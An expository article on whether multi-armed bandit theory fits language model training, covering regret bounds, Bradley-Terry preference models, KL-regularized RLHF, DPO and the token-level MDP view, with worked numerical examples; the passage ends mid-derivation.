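# Do Bandit Models of Action Fit Text Generated by Language Models?

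## Bandit problems, language models and learning from preferences

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options without knowing in advance how good each one is. After each choice, it sees how well the chosen option did, but not how the others would have done. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines that look alike but pay differently, and can find the best one only by trying them. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces research on such problems back to 1933. Medical trials were the original application, and websites now use the same mathematics to choose headlines and advertisements.

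Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn part of their behaviour in a similar way. The model produces a reply, a person or a program rates it, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. Theorists who want guarantees about this process often treat it as a bandit problem, with each possible reply as one option. But bandit theory was developed around short lists of options, or options that correspond to points in a vector space. A reply is a string of words, so whether the guarantees still hold depends on their assumptions.

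### Arms, rounds and regret

The basic model has K options, the arms, and T rounds. Each arm has its own distribution of rewards between 0 and 1, which stays the same throughout and which the learner does not know. In each round the learner picks an arm and receives a fresh draw from that arm's distribution. Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a, μ_max for the highest of these means, and a_t for the arm picked in round t. The learner's regret is the reward it lost by not having picked the best arm every time:

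R(T) = T · μ_max − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)]

Suppose a news site has three headlines for one story and expects 1,000 visitors. Readers click on headline A 30% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, but the site does not know these rates. It shows each headline to 50 people and then shows everyone else whichever did best. Compared with always showing A, the trial loses 50 × 0.1 = 5 expected clicks on B and 50 × 0.2 = 10 on C, a regret of 15. If A does best in the trial, the regret stays at 15. If B does best, the site loses another 85 expected clicks over the remaining 850 visitors, and the regret rises to 100. A longer trial makes that mistake less likely but loses more clicks during the trial, which is the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

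A regret bound is an upper limit on R(T) that holds whatever the unknown click rates are. For the trial-then-commit method with a well-chosen trial length, Slivkins proves that expected regret grows no faster than T^(2/3) · (K log T)^(1/3). A method that adapts as it goes has a smaller bound, of order √(K T log T). It keeps an interval around each arm's average reward, with half-width √(2 log T / n) after n tries, and drops an arm once its whole interval lies below another arm's. Ignoring the logarithm, quadrupling the number of rounds only doubles this bound, so the bound on regret per round halves and approaches zero as T grows.

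The K in that formula is important for what follows. An arm's interval narrows only when that arm is tried, so results for headline A don't narrow the interval around headline B.

A sample-complexity bound, unlike a regret bound, caps the number of trials a learner needs before it can stop and name an arm within some margin ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. Mistakes before that point count only as trials used, and the bound guarantees nothing in the fraction δ of runs that may fail. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that under suitable conditions a regret guarantee converts into a sample-complexity guarantee. The intuition is that if total regret over T rounds is R, the choice made in a randomly picked round falls short of the best by R/T on average.

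### Contexts and duels

Two extensions bring the model closer to language. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information, called the context, before each choice. Suppose half the site's visitors use phones and half use laptops. Phone users click on A 50% of the time and on B 10%, while laptop users click on A 10% of the time and on B 30%. The average click rates are the same as before, so A is still the best single headline, at 30%. But showing A to phone users and B to laptop users raises the click rate to 40%, so a learner that always shows A misses 100 clicks per 1,000 visitors. The learner therefore needs to learn a policy, a rule that gives each arm a probability in each context, and we measure regret against the best policy.

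The other extension changes the feedback. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two arms and sees only which one wins. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, describe the problem by the win probability for each pair of arms and use a regret that counts both arms chosen. Suppose readers prefer A to B 70% of the time and A to C 90% of the time. A's edge, the amount by which its win probability exceeds 50%, is 0.2 over B and 0.4 over C. The regret of a duel is the average of A's edges over the two arms, so it is (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3 for B against C and 0.1 for A against B. A learner in this setting commits to an answer by dueling that arm against itself, which gives no new information and, if the arm is A, adds no regret.

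This set-up may have no best arm, because readers could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Some theorists therefore look for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against every other policy. Most work on language models instead assumes there are no such cycles, using a formula given below.

### How a language model assigns a probability to a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt and the prefix (the tokens produced so far), the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the total. The program draws a token at random from this distribution, adds it to the prefix and runs the network again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. Policies that work this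 way are autoregressive. Write x for the prompt and y for the complete response, with tokens y_1 to y_n. The probability of the response is a product:

π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) · π(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · π(y_n | x, y_1, …, y_(n−1))

For instance, if a user asks for the capital of France, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and the end token a probability of 0.9 after it. The one-word response then has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The probability of "It is Paris" is the product of four token probabilities, say 0.3, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, which is about 0.23. All the other strings the model could produce share the remaining 0.23 or so.

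Computing the probability of any one response takes little compute, because the network supplies the token probabilities that are multiplied to get it, but any calculation that must go through every response is infeasible. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) writes the set of actions as V^L, all strings of up to L tokens from a vocabulary V, which is too large to list for any realistic L.

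In bandit terms, the prompt is the context, the complete response is the arm, and the language model is the policy. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses this setup for its theorems. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the setup is natural because prompts come from a dataset and the model's response to one prompt doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Each episode therefore consists of one prompt and one response. An alternative is the token-level Markov decision process, in which each token is a separate action. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) compare the two in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and observe that the bandit version is simpler.

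### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that can already follow instructions. The model produces several responses to each prompt, and people say which they prefer. These comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt for the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI trained before ChatGPT. Each ranking therefore yields 6 to 36 pairs.

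To turn pairs into numbers, the usual method assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that the Bradley-Terry model links rewards to choices:

P(y_1 beats y_2 | x) = σ(d), where d = r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The odds that y_1 is preferred are e^d to 1. Equal rewards give an even chance, and a difference of 2 gives the response with the higher reward an 88% chance. Because only differences matter, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any prediction.

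The Bradley-Terry assumption is stronger than it looks, because the win rates for two pairs of responses fix the win rate for the third. Let A, B and C now be three responses to one prompt, with the same win rates as before. A beats B with odds of 7 to 3 and beats C with odds of 9 to 1, so the odds of B beating C must be 9 ÷ (7/3), or 27 to 7, which is a win rate of 79%. The model therefore rules out cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. It also means that comparisons between some pairs give information about others.

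Noise in human judgments makes the assumption hard to check by eye. In the InstructGPT work, labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. Two labelers would agree about that often if each independently chose the better response with probability 0.84, which fits Bradley-Terry with a reward difference of about 1.7. Labelers would also agree about that often if they had quite firm tastes but some of them had different tastes from others. We cannot distinguish these cases from the agreement rate alone, and a single reward function describes only the first.

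Developers then train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a final linear layer that outputs one number. For each pair with winner y_w and loser y_l, training lowers the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the reward model's scores imply a 70% chance that the winning response is preferred, the loss on that pair is 0.36, but if the two scores are swapped, the implied chance falls to 30% and the loss rises to 1.20. The InstructGPT team also tested reward models on labelers whose judgments were not used in training. The models correctly predicted those labelers' preferences 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose judgments were used.

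### The KL-regularized objective

The last step changes the language model so that it earns more reward. Pushing for reward alone is risky, because the reward model is reliable only for responses like those it has seen. Training therefore maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model at the start of this stage:

J(π) = average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

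The average is over responses that the policy π produces. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over those responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

One can write down the best policy exactly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it as

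π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses y, so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π_opt/π_ref) + β log Z(x), and put that into J. The terms in π_ref cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the unique best choice.

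The three responses illustrate the formula. If C's reward is set to 0, the win rates imply rewards of 1.35 for B and 2.20 for A. Suppose the reference model strongly favours C, the worst of the three.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.20 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| B | 1.35 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
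| C | 0 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.08 | under 0.01 |

When β is high, the optimum stays near the reference model, so B remains more likely than A even though A is better. As β falls, probability shifts to A. A response with a reference probability of exactly zero would stay at zero for any β, which is one reason the reference model's coverage of good responses matters.

The penalty also changes what regret means. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) defines regret as the sum over rounds of J(π_opt) − J(π_t), where π_t is the policy in round t. This compares each policy with the best regularized policy instead of the best response. In the example with β = 1, J is 0.75 at the optimum and 0.45 for the unchanged reference model. A policy that always gives response A, the best response, gets a reward of 2.20 but incurs a penalty of 3.00, so its J is −0.80, which is worse than leaving the reference model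 unchanged. A small regret of this kind therefore guarantees closeness to π_opt, but how good π_opt is depends on β, the reward and the reference model.

### Direct preference optimization

The trouble with the formula for π_opt is Z(x), a sum over every possible response. The standard approach avoids it by sampling responses, scoring them with the reward model and nudging the policy towards the better ones with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO). Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization or DPO, rests on the equation r = β log(π_opt/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both contain the same β log Z(x). It cancels:

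P(y_1 beats y_2 | x) = σ( β log[π_opt(y_1 | x)/π_ref(y_1 | x)] − β log[π_opt(y_2 | x)/π_ref(y_2 | x)] )

In the table, moving from the reference to the β = 1 optimum multiplies A's probability by 4.26 and B's by 1.82. The ratio of these factors is 7/3, which equals the odds that A beats B. The preference data therefore determine how much the optimal policy shifts one response's probability relative to another's. DPO replaces π_opt with the network being trained and minimizes the negative logarithm of the preference probability over the recorded comparisons, with the winner as y_1. The loss is computed from the probabilities of responses already in the dataset, each a product of token probabilities, so training needs no sampling.

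DPO differs from a dueling bandit in two ways. A bandit learner chooses which arms to compare next, whereas DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed batch of comparisons and so does no exploration. The DPO loss also includes only the responses in that batch. How training changes the probability of other responses depends on how the network generalizes, and the derivation of DPO makes no assumptions about that.

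### How the bandit view reached text

The idea of treating a whole text as one bandit action predates chatbots. It comes from machine translation, where good reference translations are expensive but a user's judgment of a single output is easy to get. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) trained a system that proposed one translation and received one number as feedback. They simulated the user's feedback with BLEU, which scores a translation's overlap with a reference translation, and the learner never saw that reference.

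Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, extended the method to neural networks that generate text word by word. For each sentence, they sample a translation, get a score and adjust the parameters. Simulated feedback alone raised the score of a French-to-English system already trained on parliamentary proceedings by 4.08 BLEU points on news commentary and by 5.89 on TED talks. The researchers also tried pairwise preferences, which required a worse translation for comparison. They first considered reversing the model's ranking of words at every position. The output was neither fluent nor related to the source, as is true of almost any string far from what the model would normally produce, so they reversed the ranking at only one random position.

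*A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (2017), a public competition, and *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) appeared the same year. Lambert traces RLHF mainly through another line, reinforcement learning, in particular a 2017 experiment in which people compared short clips of a program playing Atari games, and from there to language models in 2019. The two lines met in the InstructGPT work of 2022, which describes its training set-up as "a bandit environment" that presents a prompt, scores the response and ends the episode. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, sees "no marked algorithmic difference" between the earlier kind of interactive translation and RLHF. Today RLHF is one component of a longer training process, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and theoretical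 work still uses the bandit framing.

The translation researchers mainly took the form of feedback from bandit theory, in which each output receives one score. Their algorithm requires an unbiased estimate of a gradient, and they judged it by translation quality on test data. It worked because it started from a trained model that already put most of its probability on sensible translations. They didn't need a regret bound for any of this, and the algorithm's success is not evidence that such a bound would be informative about text.

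### What a bound needs

In the headline example, the learner didn't need information about how A, B and C were related, because it could try each of them many times. A learner choosing responses to a prompt will never try more than a tiny fraction of them even once. A bound is then useful only if something links the values of different responses, so that a judgment on a text the learner has seen carries over to texts it has not. The candidate assumptions are that there are few enough arms to try, that similar responses have similar value (smoothness), that rewards are linear in some embedding, that there is structure in the way a response grows token by token, and that a reference model already gives good responses a reasonable probability.

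## Treating every response as a separate arm

The simplest of these assumptions is that there are few enough responses for the learner to try each one and find its value separately, as the news site did with its headlines.

### Why regret grows with the number of arms

The adaptive method that drops losing arms has a regret bound of order √(KT log T) for K arms and T rounds, and no method can do much better in the worst case. Slivkins proves that every algorithm has expected regret of at least a constant times √(KT) on some K-armed problem, and notes that a refined algorithm achieves a bound of order √(KT).

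In the hard problem, every arm gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, except for one arm, placed at random, which gives 1 slightly more often. Suppose there are 100 arms and 10,000 rounds, and the good arm gives 1 60% of the time. An even split gives each arm 100 tries, so each arm's average reward has a standard error of about 0.05. The good arm's edge of 0.1 is therefore two standard errors, and about two of the 99 ordinary arms will look that good by luck. A learner that never finds the good arm loses about 0.1 per round, or 1,000 in total, which equals √(100 × 10,000). A larger edge would be easier to detect, and a learner that missed a smaller one would lose less. With K arms and T rounds, the most damaging edge is of order √(K/T), and losing that much every round gives a total loss of order √(KT).

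A learner that adapts can do better than an even split, but only by a constant factor. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the lower bound as √(KT)/24, which is about 42 in this example. Because the proof places the good arm at random, the learner can't beat this bound by trying the arms in a clever order.

### Counting the responses

Shin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment*, apply this argument to text. In their problem the prompt stays the same, the vocabulary has n tokens, and a response has at most L. The learner picks tokens one at a time and gets a single noisy score when the response is complete. If nothing links the scores of different responses, the regret of any algorithm is, in the worst case, at least of order

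min( √(n^L · T), T )

The proof gives each complete response its own reward distribution, unrelated to the others. What remains is an ordinary bandit problem with about n^L arms. The T inside the minimum is there because a learner whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 can't lose more than 1 per round. (The algorithms that Shin and colleagues propose need a further assumption about how responses grow token by token.)

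With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of 20, about a sentence, n^L is about 10^94. Strictly, the last token has to be the end token, which leaves 19 free choices and about 10^89 responses, but this doesn't affect the conclusions below. If a service collects a billion ratings a day for a century, all for the same prompt, that is about 4 × 10^13 rounds. √(KT) is then about 6 × 10^53, while the largest possible regret is 4 × 10^13. An upper bound of order √(KT) is therefore true but uninformative, and the lower bound means that the learner can keep losing a constant amount per round for the whole century.

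Treating every response as a separate arm works only for very short responses. With a billion ratings and one-token responses, √(KT) is about 7 million, or 0.7% of the maximum loss. With two-token responses, there are already 2.5 billion arms, more than the number of ratings.

This shows that a guarantee can't be based on the number of strings. It doesn't rule out learning which texts are good, since real scores are related to one another. There are two natural arguments that the relevant number is smaller: a language model would never produce most strings, and many of the rest mean the same thing.

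### Responses the model is likely to produce

Entropy can be used to count likely responses. It is the average of −log π(y | x) over the responses a model produces, and its exponential is an effective number of options. If eight responses are equally likely, the effective number is 8. If one response has probability 0.99 and another 0.01, it is 1.06.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, turn this into an average number of choices per token, the branching factor. For responses of N tokens with total entropy H, it is

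B = exp(H/N)

A tree that splits B ways at each of N steps has B^N leaves, so B^N is the effective number of responses. The researchers compared base versions of the Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, trained only to predict text, with aligned versions that had also gone through instruction tuning and RLHF. The tasks were exam questions, news, stories, writing with banned words, and prompts of random characters. They estimated B from 50 sampled responses, keeping only the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability at each step.

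Alignment cut the branching factor (B) by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and sometimes by a factor of ten at the start of a response, from about 12 to 1.2. Yang and colleagues also measured B on story writing after successive stages of one public training pipeline. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, lowered B from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to 2.17. How much each stage contributes varies between models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, fine-tuning lowered B by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%, but in the 13-billion-parameter version the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%.

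The table turns these branching factors into effective numbers of responses by computing B^N, as if the factor were the same at every position.

| Setting | Branching factor | 20 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens equally likely | 50,000 | 10^94 | 10^940 |
| Base model, start of response | 12 | 4 × 10^21 | 7 × 10^215 |
| Stories, before fine-tuning | 4.05 | 10^12 | 3 × 10^121 |
| Stories, after fine-tuning | 2.35 | 3 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^74 |
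| Stories, after DPO or PPO | 2.17 | 5 × 10^6 | 2 × 10^67 |
| Aligned model, start of response | 1.2 | 38 | 7 × 10^15 |

In the best case, a 20-token response from a strongly aligned model, the learner faces 38 effective arms and could try them all. At 200 tokens, even this model has far too many to try. The most favourable rows describe models that have already been through preference training. But in the story pipeline, that training starts from the model with B = 2.35, so the learner faces 3 × 10^7 effective arms at 20 tokens and 2 × 10^74 at 200.

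These counts depend a good deal on how they are measured. Yang and colleagues describe their values as lower bounds, because small samples miss rare responses. In a separate test on science questions, with sampling set to favour likely tokens more strongly, the gap between models nearly vanished, with B at 1.31 for the base Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for the aligned version. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a median entropy per token of 0.02 (1.02 effective choices) for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on its own chat replies, against 1.74 (5.7 choices) when the same model reads web text. But B^N depends on the mean entropy, which can be well above the median because, when most tokens are nearly certain, the few with real alternatives supply most of the entropy.

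Studies also disagree about long responses. Yang and colleagues found that B usually falls as a response goes on, even when the prompt is random characters. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which entropy per step rose with length. The two findings may be compatible, because errors can accumulate when a model continues its own text, and Yang and colleagues suppressed some of these errors by dropping the least likely tokens at each step.

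The more serious objection is that a likely response need not be a good one. The two responses have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 under the reference model. If the rare one's reward is higher by 5β, the best KL-regularized policy multiplies its odds by e^5, or about 148, which raises its probability to 60%. The effective number of responses under the reference model is only 1.06, yet the optimal policy puts most of its probability on the response that barely adds to that count. A learner restricted to the likely responses has a guarantee only relative to the best of those responses.

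### Responses that mean the same

Entropy partly measures variety in wording. Yang and colleagues note that the branching factor ignores whether two strings mean the same thing. Their experiments also suggest that alignment narrows the output partly through style. They let a small aligned model supply the next word when a base model was unsure of it, and a few such words, mostly early in the response, sharply reduced the base model's branching factor.

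Suppose we group all responses to a prompt by meaning and ask whether a learner can work with the groups alone. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, Shen and Shu, 2026) answers this for models that operate software, where many output strings can trigger the same operation. The argument also applies to any other grouping of responses.

Write m for the meaning of response y, and leave the prompt out of the notation. The probability of a response is the probability of its meaning times the probability of that wording given the meaning:

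π(y) = π(m) · π(y | m)

The same holds for the reference model. The logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) is therefore a sum of two logarithms, one for the meaning and one for the wording. Averaging over the responses that π produces gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL between the distributions over meanings + average over m of KL(π(· | m) ‖ π_ref(· | m))

Now assume that the reward is the same for every wording of a given meaning. Average reward then depends only on how π distributes probability over meanings. The KL-regularized objective still subtracts β times the last term, which is never negative and is zero when π keeps the reference model's probabilities for the wordings within each meaning. The best policy over strings therefore uses the best policy over meanings and leaves those probabilities unchanged.

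The earlier question about the capital of France illustrates this. The reference model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.54 and "It is Paris" 0.23. Suppose both get a reward of 1, every other response is wrong and gets 0, and β is 1. If each meaning is an arm, there are two arms, right with probability 0.77 and wrong with 0.23, and the optimum raises the probability of the right answer to 0.90. If each string is an arm, the optimum is 0.63 for "Paris" and 0.27 for "It is Paris", which adds up to the same 0.90 and keeps the original ratio of the two wordings.

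If raters instead prefer the full sentence and give it 1.5, the reduction is no longer exact, because the optimum shifts probability between the two wordings and a learner that distinguishes only meanings can't do this. But if rewards within each meaning differ by at most δ, the learner can assign each meaning the midpoint of its range, which is within δ/2 of any response's reward. The best policy for these midpoints then falls short of the true optimum by at most δ. Here δ is 0.5 and the actual shortfall is about 0.03.

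So the condition is that responses with the same meaning earn equal, or nearly equal, reward. Mu and colleagues list cases that break it, such as rewards that depend on particular tokens and discounts that depend on a response's length. Learned reward models may also score paraphrases differently. Someone also has to group the responses by meaning. In software, a program decides whether two strings trigger the same operation. There is no equally definite test for advice or an essay, where a change of tone may or may not count as a change of meaning.

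Even grouping responses perfectly by meaning may leave too many arms. A factual question may have only a handful of possible answers, but in longer texts the number of possible meanings multiplies with length, as the number of strings does. If a reply can include or omit each of 40 points independently, there are 2^40, or about 10^12, possible contents.

The reduction also concerns the optimum, so it may not hold for a trained network. Mu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on simple web tasks in which each possible action had a one-token code. It succeeded on 85.0% of them. When the researchers reassigned the codes and listed the new ones in the prompt, the best action at every step stayed the same, but success fell to between 57% and 68%. Some of what the model had learned was tied to the codes instead of the actions.

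### Why adding up the parts does not work

Bandit theory already has a model for very large sets of arms built from a few parts, called the combinatorial bandit. *Combinatorial Bandits Revisited* (2015) defines each arm as a set of m basic actions chosen from d, with a reward equal to the sum of its members' rewards. A news site that picks three of 20 stories for its front page has 1,140 possible selections but only 20 unknown click rates. The feedback is called semi-bandit if the site observes the clicks on each story, and full-bandit if it observes only the total.

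Text superficially resembles a combinatorial bandit problem, with tokens as the basic actions. A rater usually gives one score for the whole response, so semi-bandit methods lack the score for each token that they require. Full-bandit methods need only the total. *Top-k Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2019) estimates the value of each item from totals alone, which is possible because each total is the sum of the chosen items' rewards.

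The score of a text is not generally a sum of values for its words. Suppose each word is a token, and consider four answers about a drug that is safe: "It is safe", "It isn't safe", "It is dangerous" and "It isn't dangerous". True answers score 1 and false ones score 0. If each score were a sum of word values, even values that depended on position, then "It is safe" and "It isn't dangerous" would have the same total as "It isn't safe" and "It is dangerous", because the two pairs contain the same words in the same positions. But the first pair totals 2 and the second totals 0, so no assignment of values to words can produce these scores, however much data the learner has.

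Some variants don't assume that the total reward is the sum of the items' rewards. In *Combinatorial Stochastic-Greedy Bandit* (2023), the learner sees only one joint reward for the whole set. The algorithm starts with an empty set, tries adding each of a random selection of items several times, keeps the item with the highest average reward, and repeats. This is closer to how a model writes, but the items have no order, and the method depends on early picks staying good as more items are added. In text, the value of a word like "isn't" depends on the words that follow it.

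### Choosing from a short list

Some decisions about how to use a language model do fit a bandit with finitely many arms. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) covers bandit methods for sending each query to one of several models, choosing how a system looks up documents, and tuning how it generates tokens. These problems have a handful of arms or a few dozen. With four models (K) and 100,000 queries (T), √(KT) is about 632, or 0.6% of the maximum loss.

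*LangSelect* (2026) uses a bandit to choose which programming language a model should write a solution in. A program that passes its tests gets a reward that falls with the number of tokens used, and a failed attempt gets 0. The learner keeps a separate linear estimate of the reward for each language, based on features of the task, and updates only the estimate for the language it tried. Its regret bound assumes rewards are linear in those features. The same few languages are available for every task, so the learner can use results from earlier tasks when choosing a language for later ones.

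Choosing among responses is harder because a list of responses to one prompt is of little use for the next. Dai, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Conversational Bandit Approach to Online Evaluation and Selection*, address this by representing responses as text embeddings. Programs on users' devices discard poor candidates, while a central server pools the preference data and adjusts the selection strategy. In tests with Llama and GPT-4o, the method beat the alternatives by at least 8.29% across different list sizes. The researchers also prove a near-optimal regret bound. The list of responses is still finite, but the arms are no longer unrelated, because the method uses an assumption about their features to apply what it learns from one response to another.

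All these guarantees compare the learner with the best item on the list. Suppose eight candidate responses to a frequent prompt have a best mean reward of 0.6, while some response that nobody sampled would earn 0.9. Over 10,000 rounds, √(KT) is about 283. The loss from omitting the better response is 0.3 per round, or 3,000 in total, and the regret doesn't include it. This loss grows in proportion to T, so better learning on the same list can't make up for it.

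A longer list is more likely to include an excellent response, but it also increases √(KT). Suppose we rank responses by quality and count the best ones as excellent, up to a total of 1% of the model's probability. Eight independent samples include an excellent response only 8% of the time. With 300 samples the chance is 95%, but √(KT) rises to about 1,732, or 17% of the maximum loss.

Slivkins describes a version of regret that makes this trade-off explicit. It fixes a base distribution over arms, ignores the best fraction ε of it, and compares the learner with the best remaining arm. 1/ε can then be thought of as the effective number of arms, and an algorithm due to Kleinberg has regret of order (1/ε) · T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, even if the true number of arms is infinite. If the reference model is the base distribution, the bound no longer depends on n^L, but it still depends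 on coverage, which is how much probability the reference model gives to good responses. If the reference model produces a correct proof of some theorem once in a million attempts, a benchmark with ε = 0.01 can ignore every correct proof, so a learner can have no regret without ever finding one.

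## One decision per response or one per token

So far, we have treated a complete response as one choice. But a language model chooses one token at a time, so we can also treat each token as a decision. When a model answers a single prompt, both descriptions have the same best policy, though they suggest different ways to train the model. The two descriptions are no longer equivalent when something other than the model, such as a search engine, adds text along the way.

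### The token-level decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a learner that makes choices in sequence. At each step, the learner picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, which depends only on the current state, the action and possibly chance. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) apply this model to text as follows.

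| | Contextual bandit | Token-level MDP |
|---|---|---|
| The learner sees | the prompt | the prompt and the prefix |
| Action | a complete response | the next token |
| What follows | the episode ends | the token joins the prefix, and the end token ends the episode |
| Reward | r(x, y) | 0 for each token until the end token, which earns r(x, y) |

Many MDPs also have a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Han and Hu use none, and Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that this is the common choice for language models. A discount would change the goal, because the learner would favour short responses. At 0.99 per token, a reward at the end of a 200-token response would count for only 14% of its value.

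### Why the two have the same optimum

Treating the whole response as one decision allows the same policies as treating each token as a decision. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a response gives the probability of that response. Conversely, a distribution over responses determines every next-token probability. The probability of a token after a given prefix is the total probability of the responses that begin with the prefix followed by that token, divided by the total probability of all responses that begin with the prefix.

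The two views also give each policy the same score. The total reward is the same, since the end token earns r(x, y) and all the others earn 0. As for the KL penalty, the probability of a response is a product, so its log-ratio is a sum over tokens:

log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] = sum over t of log[π(y_t | x, prefix)/π_ref(y_t | x, prefix)]

Averaging the term for token t over the possible next tokens gives the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that prefix. The KL divergence between complete responses is therefore the expected sum of these token-level divergences over the prefixes that π produces. The objective J(π) is the same function whether we treat the whole response or each token as a decision, so it has the same maximum.

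We can also write the optimum token by token. Let V(s) be the value of a prefix s, defined as β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of s. The value of a finished response is just its reward. If s′ is the prefix s with token a added, the best policy is

π_opt(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp((V(s′) − V(s))/β)

Multiplying these probabilities along a response cancels every intermediate value and leaves π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − V(x))/β). Since V(x) equals β log Z(x), this is the bandit formula.

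Suppose that, in the earlier example of the four answers about the safe drug, β = 0.5 and the reference model always begins with "It" and continues with "is" 80% of the time. After "is", it picks "safe" or "dangerous" with equal probability. After "isn't", it picks "dangerous" 10% of the time.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is safe | 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
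| It is dangerous | 0 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| It isn't safe | 0 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| It isn't dangerous | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The value is 0.65 at the start, 0.72 after "It is" and 0.25 after "It isn't". The token formula raises the probability of "is" to 0.91 and the probability of "safe" after "It is" to 0.88. Their product is the 0.80 in the table.

This argument holds only if the transition is known and deterministic, meaning that when the model picks a token, exactly that token is added to the prefix. The argument doesn't make the learning problem smaller, because Shin and colleagues' lower bound in the previous section already applied to a learner that picks tokens one at a time and gets one score at the end.

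### What the equivalence leaves open

Two problems with the same optimum can still differ in how easily an algorithm finds it. Computing the token formula exactly is just as infeasible as computing Z(x). Although each step involves one vocabulary instead of all possible responses, V(s) is an average over every completion of the prefix.

The more practical difference is in credit assignment, working out how much each token contributed to the reward. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the basic policy-gradient method samples a response, subtracts a baseline such as the average reward from the response's reward, and changes the log-probability of every token in proportion to the difference. In the example, the reference model's average reward is 0.42 and a sampled "It is dangerous" scores 0, so both "is" and "dangerous" receive −0.42, even though "is" was a good choice.

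Token-level credit instead gives each token the change in expected reward it causes. Choosing "is" raises the expected reward from 0.42 to 0.50, and then choosing "dangerous" lowers it to 0, so the credits are +0.08 and −0.50. Whole-response credit gives "is" +0.58 when "safe" follows and −0.42 when "dangerous" does, which also averages to +0.08. Both methods therefore estimate the same gradient, but the token-level estimate is less noisy.

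That advantage depends on knowing the expected reward after each prefix, which PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate. Han and Hu note that a value function over prefixes is often hard to learn, and errors in it can bias the gradient.

### DPO read token by token

The original derivation of the DPO loss starts from the bandit formula. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the same loss from the token-level MDP. Rearranging the token formula gives

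β log[π_opt(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] = V(s′) − V(s)

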